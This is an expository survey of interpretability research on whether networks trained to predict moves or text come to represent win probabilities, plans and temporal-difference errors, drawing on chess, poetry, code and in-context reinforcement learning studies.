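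The gap also partly reflects how the networks choose their moves. The value-trained networks score every legal move, or every position one move ahead, and pick the best. The third network chooses in one step. Ruoss and colleagues report a similar difference for AlphaZero. Without search, it was rated 1777 when it played by its policy output and 1992 when it used its value output to compare moves.

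The comparison shows that training on move labels produces weaker play, but it doesn't measure how much value information the third network contains. *Playing Dumb* showed that a network can represent information that its moves do not reflect. And because the labels were Stockfish's moves, even a successful probe would not show what a network learns from human moves.

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model designed to play like people and trained on 91 million Lichess games. Its 355-million-parameter transformer has three outputs, which predict the next move, how long the player will think, and who will win. The loss for the win prediction is the squared difference between the estimate and the final result, counted as 1 for a White win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a Black win.

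This training gave Allie a value function for human play. Its estimates correlated with the results of new games about as well as Stockfish's did, and sometimes slightly better. Stockfish evaluates only the position, while Allie also receives the players' ratings. If winning requires finding six difficult moves, Allie can give a beginner a lower chance of winning than a grandmaster.

Allie also predicts resignation as a move. It resigns when that is the most likely move and its value output indicates a nearly certain loss. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of the others. This doesn't show that predicting resignations is enough to produce a value estimate, because the rule also relied on an output trained on game results.

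Allie played much better when the researchers used its value output to guide a search. Against opponents rated 2500, it performed at a rating of 2136 when it sampled moves from its predictions, and at 2528 with a search that spent longer on positions where a human would. The policy output also guided the search, so the improvement can't be credited to value alone. Still, the improvement suggests that copying human moves leaves a good deal of playing strength unused.

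### How far these representations can be trusted

A network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still have an unreliable model of the game. Keyon Vafa and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network with high next-token accuracy can have a badly wrong model of the rules. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested this by having an opponent try to make chess networks play illegal moves. The opponent always chose the legal move that led the network to assign the highest probability to some illegal reply.

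The opponent forced errors from all 24 networks, which were trained on random games, human games and engine games. The networks trained on large datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. But the opponent forced an error in 97% of games against a network trained on next-token prediction with 10 million random games. Against one trained on 16 million human games, it succeeded in just under 40% of games, rising to 86% when the games began with 60 random moves.

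Balogh and Jelasity attribute the better result for human games to people choosing good moves, so the network concentrates on a few familiar options and rarely reaches strange positions. Illegal moves and terrible moves are both absent from the records of such games, so next-token training gives the network no way to distinguish them. A low probability therefore doesn't show that the network represents a move as bad.

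Adversarial tests also cast doubt on whether networks use the board that probes read from their activations. An opponent that tried to confuse the board probe was often less effective at forcing illegal moves than one that moved at random. When the first opponent forced an illegal move from the network trained on human games, the move was usually illegal even on the board that the probe had read. The probe often read the position correctly when the network played an illegal move.

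This seems to conflict with Karvonen's edits, which changed the network's moves in the expected way. The results may differ because the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, whereas Karvonen's board probes were most accurate at layer 6 of the 8-layer model and layer 12 of the 16-layer model. A network might use its representation of the board to choose a move in the middle layers and make little use of it in the last. If so, a failed intervention on a value estimate in the last layer would not show that earlier layers don't use that estimate.

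*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also provides evidence of broader generalisation, reporting nearly perfect accuracy at identifying legal moves on boards unlike those in training. No opponent chose these boards to expose the network's weaknesses, so both findings can be true.

"OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", a 2024 online post, makes the related criticism that Othello-GPT works out the board from many separate rules of thumb instead of applying the rules of the game consistently. A network trained on chess games could estimate value in a similar way, for instance with separate rules for extra pieces, exposed kings and advanced pawns.

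It would still be a value estimate, because a value function is defined by what it estimates, whatever method it uses. Chess programs have long evaluated positions by adding up rules of this kind. But such an estimate might fail in unusual positions. Even networks trained on value labels have this problem. Ruoss and colleagues' nine-million-parameter network had a rating of 2054 in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

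### Testing a move predictor for win probability

None of these studies took a network that had learned only from moves, probed it for the probability of winning, and then changed that estimate to see how its move predictions responded. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) trained networks on Lichess records, then fine-tuned them on 50,000 labelled examples to test how well they could learn to sort positions into nine bands of Stockfish evaluations. Fine-tuning changes a network, so the result can't show what the networks represented beforehand.

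*What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026), the nearest equivalent in robotics, probes robot-control models for signs of whether an attempt will succeed. It compares attempts at the same task at the same point in each attempt, so that a probe can't do well just by recognising an easy task or a late stage. It then uses the probe's output to choose between possible actions, without changing the model.

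A chess version of the experiment would need records without results, engine scores or symbols for checkmate. If the records end where players resigned, predicting the end requires some idea of who is losing. Training a second network on games cut off at random points would show how much the value estimate depends on where the records end.

The probe also needs the right target. The results of human games measure value under the policies that the network learned to predict, while Stockfish's scores assume nearly perfect play. The two disagree most in positions that amateurs tend to misplay. If the network estimates how well the players it models will do, its activations in those positions should track the human results more closely than they track Stockfish's scores.

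Several simpler explanations could account for a successful probe:

- **The network's random structure.** A probe for winning should be much more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, as Karvonen's probe for skill was.
- **Material count.** Players often estimate who is ahead by giving a queen nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three, and a pawn one. A linear probe could add up these points itself, just as it could add up the discs in Othello.
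- **Other information about the game.** The move number and the players' ratings also help to predict the result.

The most convincing test would compare positions that have equal material, come from the same stage of the game and involve similar players, but differ in the chances of winning. The probe should also beat a separate baseline model that receives a full description of the board. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used this kind of baseline to test whether a network represented future moves, and also gave the baseline the correct first move.

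Allie is a useful upper reference point for linear probes. Its value output is a linear layer on the transformer's final activations, followed by a function that keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, so it has almost the same form as a linear probe. But Allie's training also adjusted the rest of the network to improve the value estimate. Researchers could train an identical output on a frozen network of the same size that had learned only to predict moves. Comparing the accuracy of the two outputs would show how much of Allie's value function comes from move prediction alone.

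An intervention would then lower the estimate for the player about to move. If the network uses this estimate, resignations and the desperate gambles of losing players should become more likely. The outputs of the probes for the board and for skill should barely change, and random changes of the same size should have little effect. These results would show that the network uses a player's prospects to predict behaviour. To test whether it also compares moves by their value, researchers would have to change the estimate for the position that a particular move leads to. They can do this only if the network represents such positions before making the move. Research on look-ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero has investigated whether that network does.

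## Representing later moves and words before they are produced

A network that picks a move because of where it leads has to represent something about later moves or positions before it makes that move. Researchers have found such representations in Leela Chess Zero, in language models, and in networks trained to predict how simulated agents move. They usually call these representations plans, which are different from value estimates.

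### How a plan differs from a value

A plan specifies what comes later, such as "go right, then push" in the two-move game. Its value is how good that plan is, which in this case is a 90% chance of winning.

A network can estimate the value of a position without representing later moves, and vice versa. A network that only adds up the pieces on each side of a chessboard has a rough value estimate but no plan. One that has memorised a famous game can represent the next ten moves without representing who is winning.

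Anyone who chooses between plans by their likely results needs values to compare them. A predictor instead has to work out which plan the player or writer is following. The most likely plan isn't always the best one, as when the player habitually waits in the state Right.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares the way a language model treats a token. Even without search, it has a Lichess rating above 2600.

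The developers of this network used supervised training on the results of tree searches run by an earlier Leela model, not on records of human moves. The network has one output for the move and another for the chances of a win, draw or loss. This means that a search had already compared the options, and that the network was trained explicitly to estimate value. Leela can show that a transformer can look ahead in a single pass, but not that it would learn to do so by predicting people's moves.

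Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple rules would fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning first move and a known best continuation. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also removed those that Leela itself got wrong, because there was no reason to expect it to represent the right continuation. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

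In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. Sacrifices like this are unusually common in the filtered set. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. The main results are weaker in the puzzles where it lands elsewhere.

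The researchers then used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For each puzzle, they chose a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the altered board.

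At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. As expected, patching the altered square or the first move's landing square also had large effects at some layers. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

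Information about the third move also has to reach the part of the network that chooses the first. A transformer copies information from one position to another using components called attention heads. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the strongest connection in one head of layer 12 ran from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

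Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Each connects squares according to the legal moves of a particular piece, and the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move was a rook move, the researchers blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. Across puzzles with more than three moves, blocking the heads for the piece that makes the third move reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

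A simple probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The probe also received the first move's landing square. It was tested only on puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves, so its accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where several continuations are reasonable.

Together, the probe and the interventions are good evidence that Leela represents a later move and uses it to choose the current one. But they cover only one line of play per puzzle. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares different lines, for which it would need values.

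### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves and to positions with two good options. Probes became less accurate for more distant moves. For the seventh move, their accuracy was low but still better than that of probes on an untrained network. The layer 12 head that Jenner and colleagues had identified also carried information back from the fifth move in some puzzles, especially those ending in checkmate. Another head in the same layer was more important when there was no checkmate.

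The size of the effects depended heavily on which squares the moves shared. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle, unless a reply landed on the same square as one of the player's own moves. Probes could still decode the replies, so Leela may use them in a way that patching doesn't detect. This gap in the evidence matters because looking ahead in chess normally requires working out what the opponent will do.

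For the test of alternatives, Cruz selected 609 puzzles, each with two lines of play that start with different moves. Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disrupting the square of the *third* move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares where the two lines lead. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing that a network uses action values.

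Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. They also don't isolate a numerical estimate of how good each line is. The disruption could have removed evidence that the first line works without changing any overall estimate of Leela's chances.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

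The model represented possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than writing most of the line and then looking for one. The researchers found this by approximating parts of the model with a more interpretable network of 30 million features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. At the line break, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which in turn made "rabbit" more likely at the end of the line.

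The researchers then suppressed both words and activated a feature for "green". This changed the probability of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. In one example from *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line no longer compares the man's hunger to an animal's, because that comparison would not lead to "habit".

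This is a plan by any ordinary definition, and the model even represented two candidate endings, but the plan need not involve a value. The model may have chosen "rabbit" because it was the more probable ending, without estimating how good each poem would be.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They report that, across all their experiments, their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The model they studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had been through post-training, so the planning may not have come from next-token prediction alone.

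### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Later studies tested open models of different sizes, including base models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word (*forward planning*) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*).

For example, the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in the Qwen-3 family of models. When the correct article was "an", the model with 14 billion parameters chose it more than 80% of the time. The two smallest models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a".

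The models had features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", and interventions showed that these features affected the article before it. Deleting them made "an" less likely where the model had originally been right, and strengthening them made "an" much more likely where the model had been wrong. The effect was much weaker when the researchers stopped the features from acting through later features. This is evidence that the "accountant" features don't just happen to raise the probability of "an" directly.

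Results on two other tests of agreement were mixed:

- **"Is" or "are".** After a sentence such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left", a model has to choose the verb before stating how many remain. Models with at least 8 billion parameters always got this right. Smaller ones often wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the answer early enough.
- **Spanish articles.** No model chose the feminine article "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and changing the features for the planned noun had little effect.

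Most of these experiments used instruction-tuned models, but Hanna and Ameisen also compared their accuracy with that of the base versions. Base models with at least 1.7 billion parameters chose "an" more reliably than the tuned ones. They did worse on "is", which Hanna and Ameisen attribute to the emphasis on mathematics in instruction tuning. The comparison measured only the models' choices, not the features behind them, but it suggests that models can learn to prepare for a word one step ahead without post-training.

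### Do models prepare for a rhyme?

Rhyming requires planning over a longer distance, and the evidence for it is less consistent. Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models showed forward planning, because replacing the features for one rhyme with those for another made the second line end in the new rhyme in about 40% of cases.

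The researchers found little backward planning. Changing the rhyme features also changed the words in the middle of the line. But with the features still set to the new rhyme, the models were about as likely to end the line with it after the original words as after the changed ones. The models mostly seemed to retrieve the rhyme near the end of the line.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines with different rhymes, such as "pain" and "sick", and added a multiple of it at a single token. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Except in the weakest base models, steering usually worked about as often as the model rhymed without it.

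The test for backward planning was to delete the first line and the final word of the second, then ask the model to supply the missing word. Every model recovered the original rhyme from the remaining words more often than chance. For example, "golden" makes "light" a likely ending even to someone who hasn't seen the first line. After steering, the models recovered the new rhyme from the remaining words at a similar rate.

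These findings may be compatible. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak hint in the second could change the result. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the altered rhyme features, which gave the model a strong cue, so any hint from the earlier words may have added little. The models may prepare slightly for a rhyme without choosing a word in advance as clearly as Claude chose "rabbit".

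### Stored rhymes and repeated look-ups

A model can also produce rhymes without storing a plan, by looking back at the end of the first line when it needs the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, particularly in the larger models. Ma and Rui then replaced the activations at that position with those from a prompt with a different rhyme.

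The table gives the percentage of second lines that switched to the other prompt's rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the information at the line break. About halfway through its layers, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. In the other models, replacing the activations at the line break had almost no effect, even where a probe could read the rhyme from them. These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is very large, and a separate steering experiment on the largest model of each family found the same pattern.

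Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that next-token pretraining can teach a model to store information and use it later to rhyme. Most of the base models they tested did not show the effect, so pretraining doesn't reliably produce it.

Even in the Gemma models, the stored information may be less than a full plan. The first line already determines the sound of the rhyme, so a representation of "-ight" could be copied from that line. Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are stronger evidence of planning, because neither word had appeared in the prompt.

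### Predicting a response from its prompt

Some studies define planning more broadly. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes to predict features of a model's whole response from its activations at the end of the prompt. The probes did better than chance at predicting the response's length, the number of steps in a solution, and which animal would appear in a story. They worked on both base and fine-tuned models, but better on fine-tuned ones. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct, which is closer to an estimate of the model's own success than to a plan.

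A successful probe doesn't show that the model has chosen anything in advance. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting this way requires no planning. A prompt can also make some responses likely before the model has settled on one. If a story begins beside a pond, a probe that detects the pond will often correctly predict a frog.

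Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment, then replaced every layer's activations at the end of one prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change. The models could evidently choose the animal using the rest of the prompt, or choose it later in the story.

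Ma and Rui found that in ordinary text, a linear probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from how common each token is. But in couplets, probes at the line break could often predict the rhyming word about eight tokens later. Models therefore seem to represent distant words mainly when the text constrains what those words can be, as a rhyme does.

### Competing plans in computer code

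Computer programs contain many such constraints, because an early line often makes sense only given a later one. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) developed a partly automated method to detect planning when a model writes code. The method looks for a feature that promotes a later token, then suppresses that feature. The researchers count it as planning if the suppression changes the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and the later token never appears.

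They applied the method to Gemma-2-2B. Given the same line about a carrot, the instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the researchers found no sign of planning. The features for "habit" mattered only immediately before the model wrote the word. On 60 programming tasks that this version had solved, the method identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and was inconclusive for the other 36.

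The base version solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. The sample is small, and the task selection favoured the instruction-tuned model. However, the researchers also found plans inside the base model, including some for wrong answers.

One task was to write a function that calculates tetrahedral numbers, whose formula is n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. Before writing the formula, the instruction-tuned model had active features for the "2" in (n + 2). The base model had these too, but it also had active features for a minus sign, which belonged to an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct one.

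This example shows especially clearly the difference between representing a plan and estimating its value. The base model represented parts of two plans and followed the one that failed. Any estimate it had of which formula would work did not determine which plan it followed. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans rather than creating the ability to plan.

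### Subgoals in networks that predict behaviour

Language models' pretraining data is too large and varied for researchers to control. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training small networks from scratch on the behaviour of simulated agents. The agents had to visit coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls. Some moved around a simple grid, and others controlled the joints of a four-legged robot.

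The networks learned to predict each agent's next action and, as a secondary objective, its next observation. The data came from expert agents of varying quality and included no rewards, goals or task descriptions.

In the grid world, linear probes could identify the agent's current subgoal from the network's activations. Their predictions became more confident as the agent's moves revealed more about where it was going. These predictions correspond to the probability of each goal given the behaviour so far in the earlier mixture of agents. People made the same inference in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues, but the network learned it by predicting actions.

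Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether they could use these representations to control the networks' behaviour. They froze each network and, for every subgoal, trained a small linear controller that altered the activations partway through the network. Activating the controllers in the right order made the networks complete new tasks at a high rate, including longer sequences of subgoals in orders they had not been trained on.

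A linear controller is too simple to navigate around walls, so much of the skill must have been in the frozen network. But the controllers did not come from prediction alone, because the researchers used the correct subgoal labels to train them and to choose when each one was active. The controllers' training data also showed better performance than the original data. In a later version, a second network learned to produce and switch controllers without labels. With rewards added, this system solved tasks on which ordinary reinforcement learning had failed.

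These results are strong evidence that predicting actions can teach a network to represent goals that take many steps to reach, but only indirect evidence of a value function. To choose the next step towards a location behind a wall, a network could estimate how far the agent would be from the location after each possible step, which would amount to an action value for that goal. It could instead have learned which way agents usually turn in similar places. The probes identified the agent's subgoal, but not its distance from that subgoal or its chance of success.

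The controllers also show how a predictor can act in a goal-directed way without a fixed goal. The network predicted whichever goal the agent appeared to have until the intervention made it head for whichever location the researchers selected.

### Planning learned from rewards

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning matters because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game through model-free reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards and without a separate model for simulating the game. According to Nainani and colleagues' summary, Bush's team found internal states that encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle.

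Predictors have similar representations. The subgoal networks represent a destination many steps away, and Gemma-3-27B passes information about a later word to the position where the model begins a line. Claude and the Gemma-2-2B base model can each represent more than one possible continuation. None of these experiments showed a predictor ranking its plans by how well they would turn out.

Unlike a predictor, the Sokoban agent is trained to avoid plans that fail. If a plan traps a box, the agent loses reward, and training makes that plan less likely. A language model gets a lower loss for predicting a programmer's wrong formula if the programmer really wrote it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan, because without teacher forcing they have to continue from their own mistakes.

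The two-move game suggests a way to tell these kinds of planning apart. In the state Right, a network that predicts the original player should represent "wait" more strongly than "push", because the player usually waits. An agent trained to win should represent "push" more strongly, because pushing wins more often. If the predictor also represented that pushing wins more often, it would have a value estimate as well as a plan, even though it would still predict "wait".

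## Computing values from rewards given in the prompt

A model could learn that pushing wins more often in the state Right if its prompt listed the moves and results of enough earlier games. Researchers call it *in-context reinforcement learning* when a prompt lists states, actions and rewards, and the model's choices improve as the list grows. The model's weights stay fixed, so the improvement can come only from the longer context, as *Reward Is Enough* (2025) points out.

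### Predicting someone who is learning

Next-token training could produce this ability because some text records people learning by trial and error. Suppose a beginner plays 100 games from the state Right. The beginner pushes half the time in the first 50 games, notices that pushing usually wins, and pushes 90% of the time in the last 50. A model that predicts a 70% chance of pushing in every game, which is the overall average, has an average loss of 0.61. A model that predicts 50% for the first 50 games and 90% for the last 50 has an average loss of 0.51.

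A model could get much of this improvement by counting recent moves, but its predictions would change only after the beginner had switched. A model that uses the results of the games can predict the switch in advance. The most accurate method would be to apply the beginner's learning rule to those results, which means estimating how good each move now looks to the beginner.

In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a training method. They ran reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and recorded each algorithm's history, from its first poor attempts to its final policy. They then trained a transformer to predict the recorded actions, using the same logarithmic loss as next-token prediction. On new tasks, the transformer improved by trial and error without any change to its weights, and it needed less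 experience than the algorithms it had learned from.

One test was a *bandit*, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. The rewards favoured odd-numbered options 95% of the time during training and even-numbered options 95% of the time during testing. The transformer still learned which options gave higher rewards. A second transformer, trained only on the play of experts that had already finished learning, did poorly in both conditions because its data contained no examples of learning to imitate.

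The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, introduced by Lee, Xie and colleagues in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), is instead trained to predict the best action in a given state from a set of past interactions with the task. On bandits with five options, it was less easily misled by a few lucky results than a method that picks the option with the highest average reward so far. It also explored new options, although it had not been trained to explore. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes its behaviour as three implicit steps: working out which tasks fit the data, sampling one of them, and acting optimally for that task. A network could do this without representing how much reward any action will bring.

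Both methods rely on data that ordinary text mostly lacks. Algorithm Distillation used the histories of algorithms that were learning from rewards, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer used the best actions as labels, supplied by a source that already had them. These results show that predicting actions can teach a network to learn from rewards in its prompt, but they don't show that predicting web text has the same effect.

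### TD errors in Llama 3 70B

The main evidence from a language model comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, on three tasks described in plain text.

In the Two-Step Task, the player goes left or right to reach a state marked by an apple or an orange, then goes left or right again to earn points. The first move never earns points, so a good player has to value it by the state it leads to. Llama played 100 runs of 30 games, with random moves in the first seven games of each run to help it explore. It often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance.

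The researchers compared Llama with *Q-learning*, a form of TD learning that estimates action values for the best policy. Its TD error after taking action a in state s is

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ an action available there. Suppose a Q-learning agent values going left at the start at 3 points. In the apple state, it values going right at 5 points and going left at 2. It goes left, sees the apple and earns nothing. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the error is 0 + 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95. The study's learning rate was 0.1, so the value of going left at the start rises by a tenth of the error, to 3.195. The agent then goes right and earns 9 points. The game is over, so the error is 9 − 5 = 4, and the value of going right in the apple state rises to 5.4.

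To look for such quantities inside Llama, the researchers recorded its activations just before each choice. On each of Llama's 80 layers, they trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few active features. They also fed the same games to a Q-learning agent and calculated its action values and TD errors at every step. For each quantity, they then looked for the feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

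In the second task, Grid World, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents as they learned to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. In the third, it predicted the next word in a random walk through a network of 15 words, with no rewards. The table shows how well the best features matched the TD error and what happened when the researchers set those features to zero.

| Task | Correlation with TD error | Effect of deleting the features |
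|---|---|---|
| Two-Step Task | 0.58 | Llama earned fewer points, and its choices were less like Q-learning |
| Grid World | At least 0.75 for each of four features | Llama predicted the agents' moves much less accurately |
| Word network | 0.60 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the maximum possible was 25% |

Deleting a single feature was enough to produce the effect in the Two-Step Task. Multiplying that feature by −10 also weakened the match between later layers and the agent's action values. In the first two tasks, deleting the features that correlated least with the TD error had little effect. Other features tracked the action values. Two other models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B, showed similar correlations, although both played the Two-Step Task less well.

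The third task has no rewards, but TD learning can also predict where a walk will go. The *successor representation* gives how often the walk is expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. If the states had rewards, multiplying each state's expected visits by its reward and adding the results would give a value. Llama's features matched this representation better than they matched a table of single-step transition probabilities (0.62 against 0.49).

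### TD learning inside attention layers

A transformer can carry out TD learning in a single pass. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) constructed weights that make each layer perform one round of TD updates on all the transitions in the prompt. Their transformer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax.

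Suppose the prompt for the two-move game lists each state with its average reward and the probabilities of the states that follow, and every estimate starts at zero. The first layer gives Left a value of 0.5 and Right a value of 0.3, because the rewards come immediately after those states. The second layer uses these values to give Start its value of 0.4. Each additional layer lets the network account for rewards one step further away. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that, for a prompt of this kind, the error shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows.

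Training can also find these weights. Wang, Blaser and colleagues trained a transformer to estimate values on many randomly generated tasks, and its weights converged to the ones they had constructed. Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that such weights reach the lowest possible loss for two standard ways of training value estimates.

Work from 2026 makes the theory more realistic:

- *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) extends the construction to softmax attention, which language models normally use.
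- *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) covers models that write out intermediate steps, with each step acting as another TD update.
- *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how much context TD learning needs.

The results about training use a loss that rewards accurate value estimates, so they do not explain why next-token prediction would lead to TD learning. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) comes closer, because its theory covers networks trained to predict actions, including Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. But it assumes that the training data contains the actions of a learning algorithm or an expert. Demircan and colleagues suggest that TD learning might help next-token prediction by giving a model a more general picture of a task. They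 did not trace how Llama computes its TD-like features, so it is unknown whether Llama's layers do anything like the constructed ones.

### Simpler explanations for the features

A feature could match the TD error because it tracks something simpler, such as a running average of the points each choice has earned. To test this, Demircan and colleagues compared Q-learning with a myopic model, which is Q-learning with a discount factor of zero. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better, but its total loss was only about 5% lower (2,729 against 2,864).

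The Two-Step Task doesn't separate the two explanations very well. On the second move of each game, the myopic error equals the TD error because nothing comes afterwards. In the worked example, both are 4. They differ only on the first move, where the myopic error is always zero and the TD error in the example is 1.95. The researchers also averaged the TD error over the last four moves, which mixes first and second moves. Correlations for first moves alone would be more informative.

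Some of the evidence favours TD errors. When the researchers changed which state each first move led to, the feature jumped as Llama arrived in an unexpected state, before it had earned any points there. A running average of points would not change at that moment. A general signal of surprise would, but in the word network a measure of surprise correlated only weakly with Llama's features (0.18).

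Another possible strategy is to copy the best game so far. On the original grid, copying predicted the agents' moves about as well as Llama did. On a seven-by-seven grid with a new starting point each time, copying was no better than chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves. Llama's features also matched Q-learning's action values more closely than they matched the values implied by copying.

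However, the grid experiments do not rule out the possibility that the network uses the direction to the goal rather than computing values. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small Decision-Pretrained Transformer to find rewards on five-by-five grids. A probe could read the value of each square accurately, but it was even more accurate when they defined value by straight-line distance to the goal. Further tests suggested that the network calculated the angle from its current position to the goal and moved in that direction.

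In branching mazes, Fang and Rajan's probe could read values only within two or three steps of the reward. The network seemed to mark the remembered moves that lay on the route to the reward, then check whether its current position was on that route. They conclude that the network used neither value estimates nor step-by-step planning, even though it learned new mazes faster than Q-learning.

Llama may work differently, because it is far larger and had different training. But its Grid World prompts gave the agent's coordinates at every step. Squares nearer the goal have higher values, so a feature for distance to the goal would correlate with the action values. The study doesn't compare its features with distance. Distance in steps would serve as a value estimate in this game, but a model could calculate it from the coordinates without TD learning.

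Another control suggests that Llama did not treat the points purely as rewards. Removing them from the Grid World prompts made its predictions worse in later trials. Swapping the plus and minus signs had a smaller effect, even though it made the goal the only square with a penalty. A model that learned only from the points should do worse with reversed rewards than with none. Llama may have used the unusual score partly as a marker of where the goal was.

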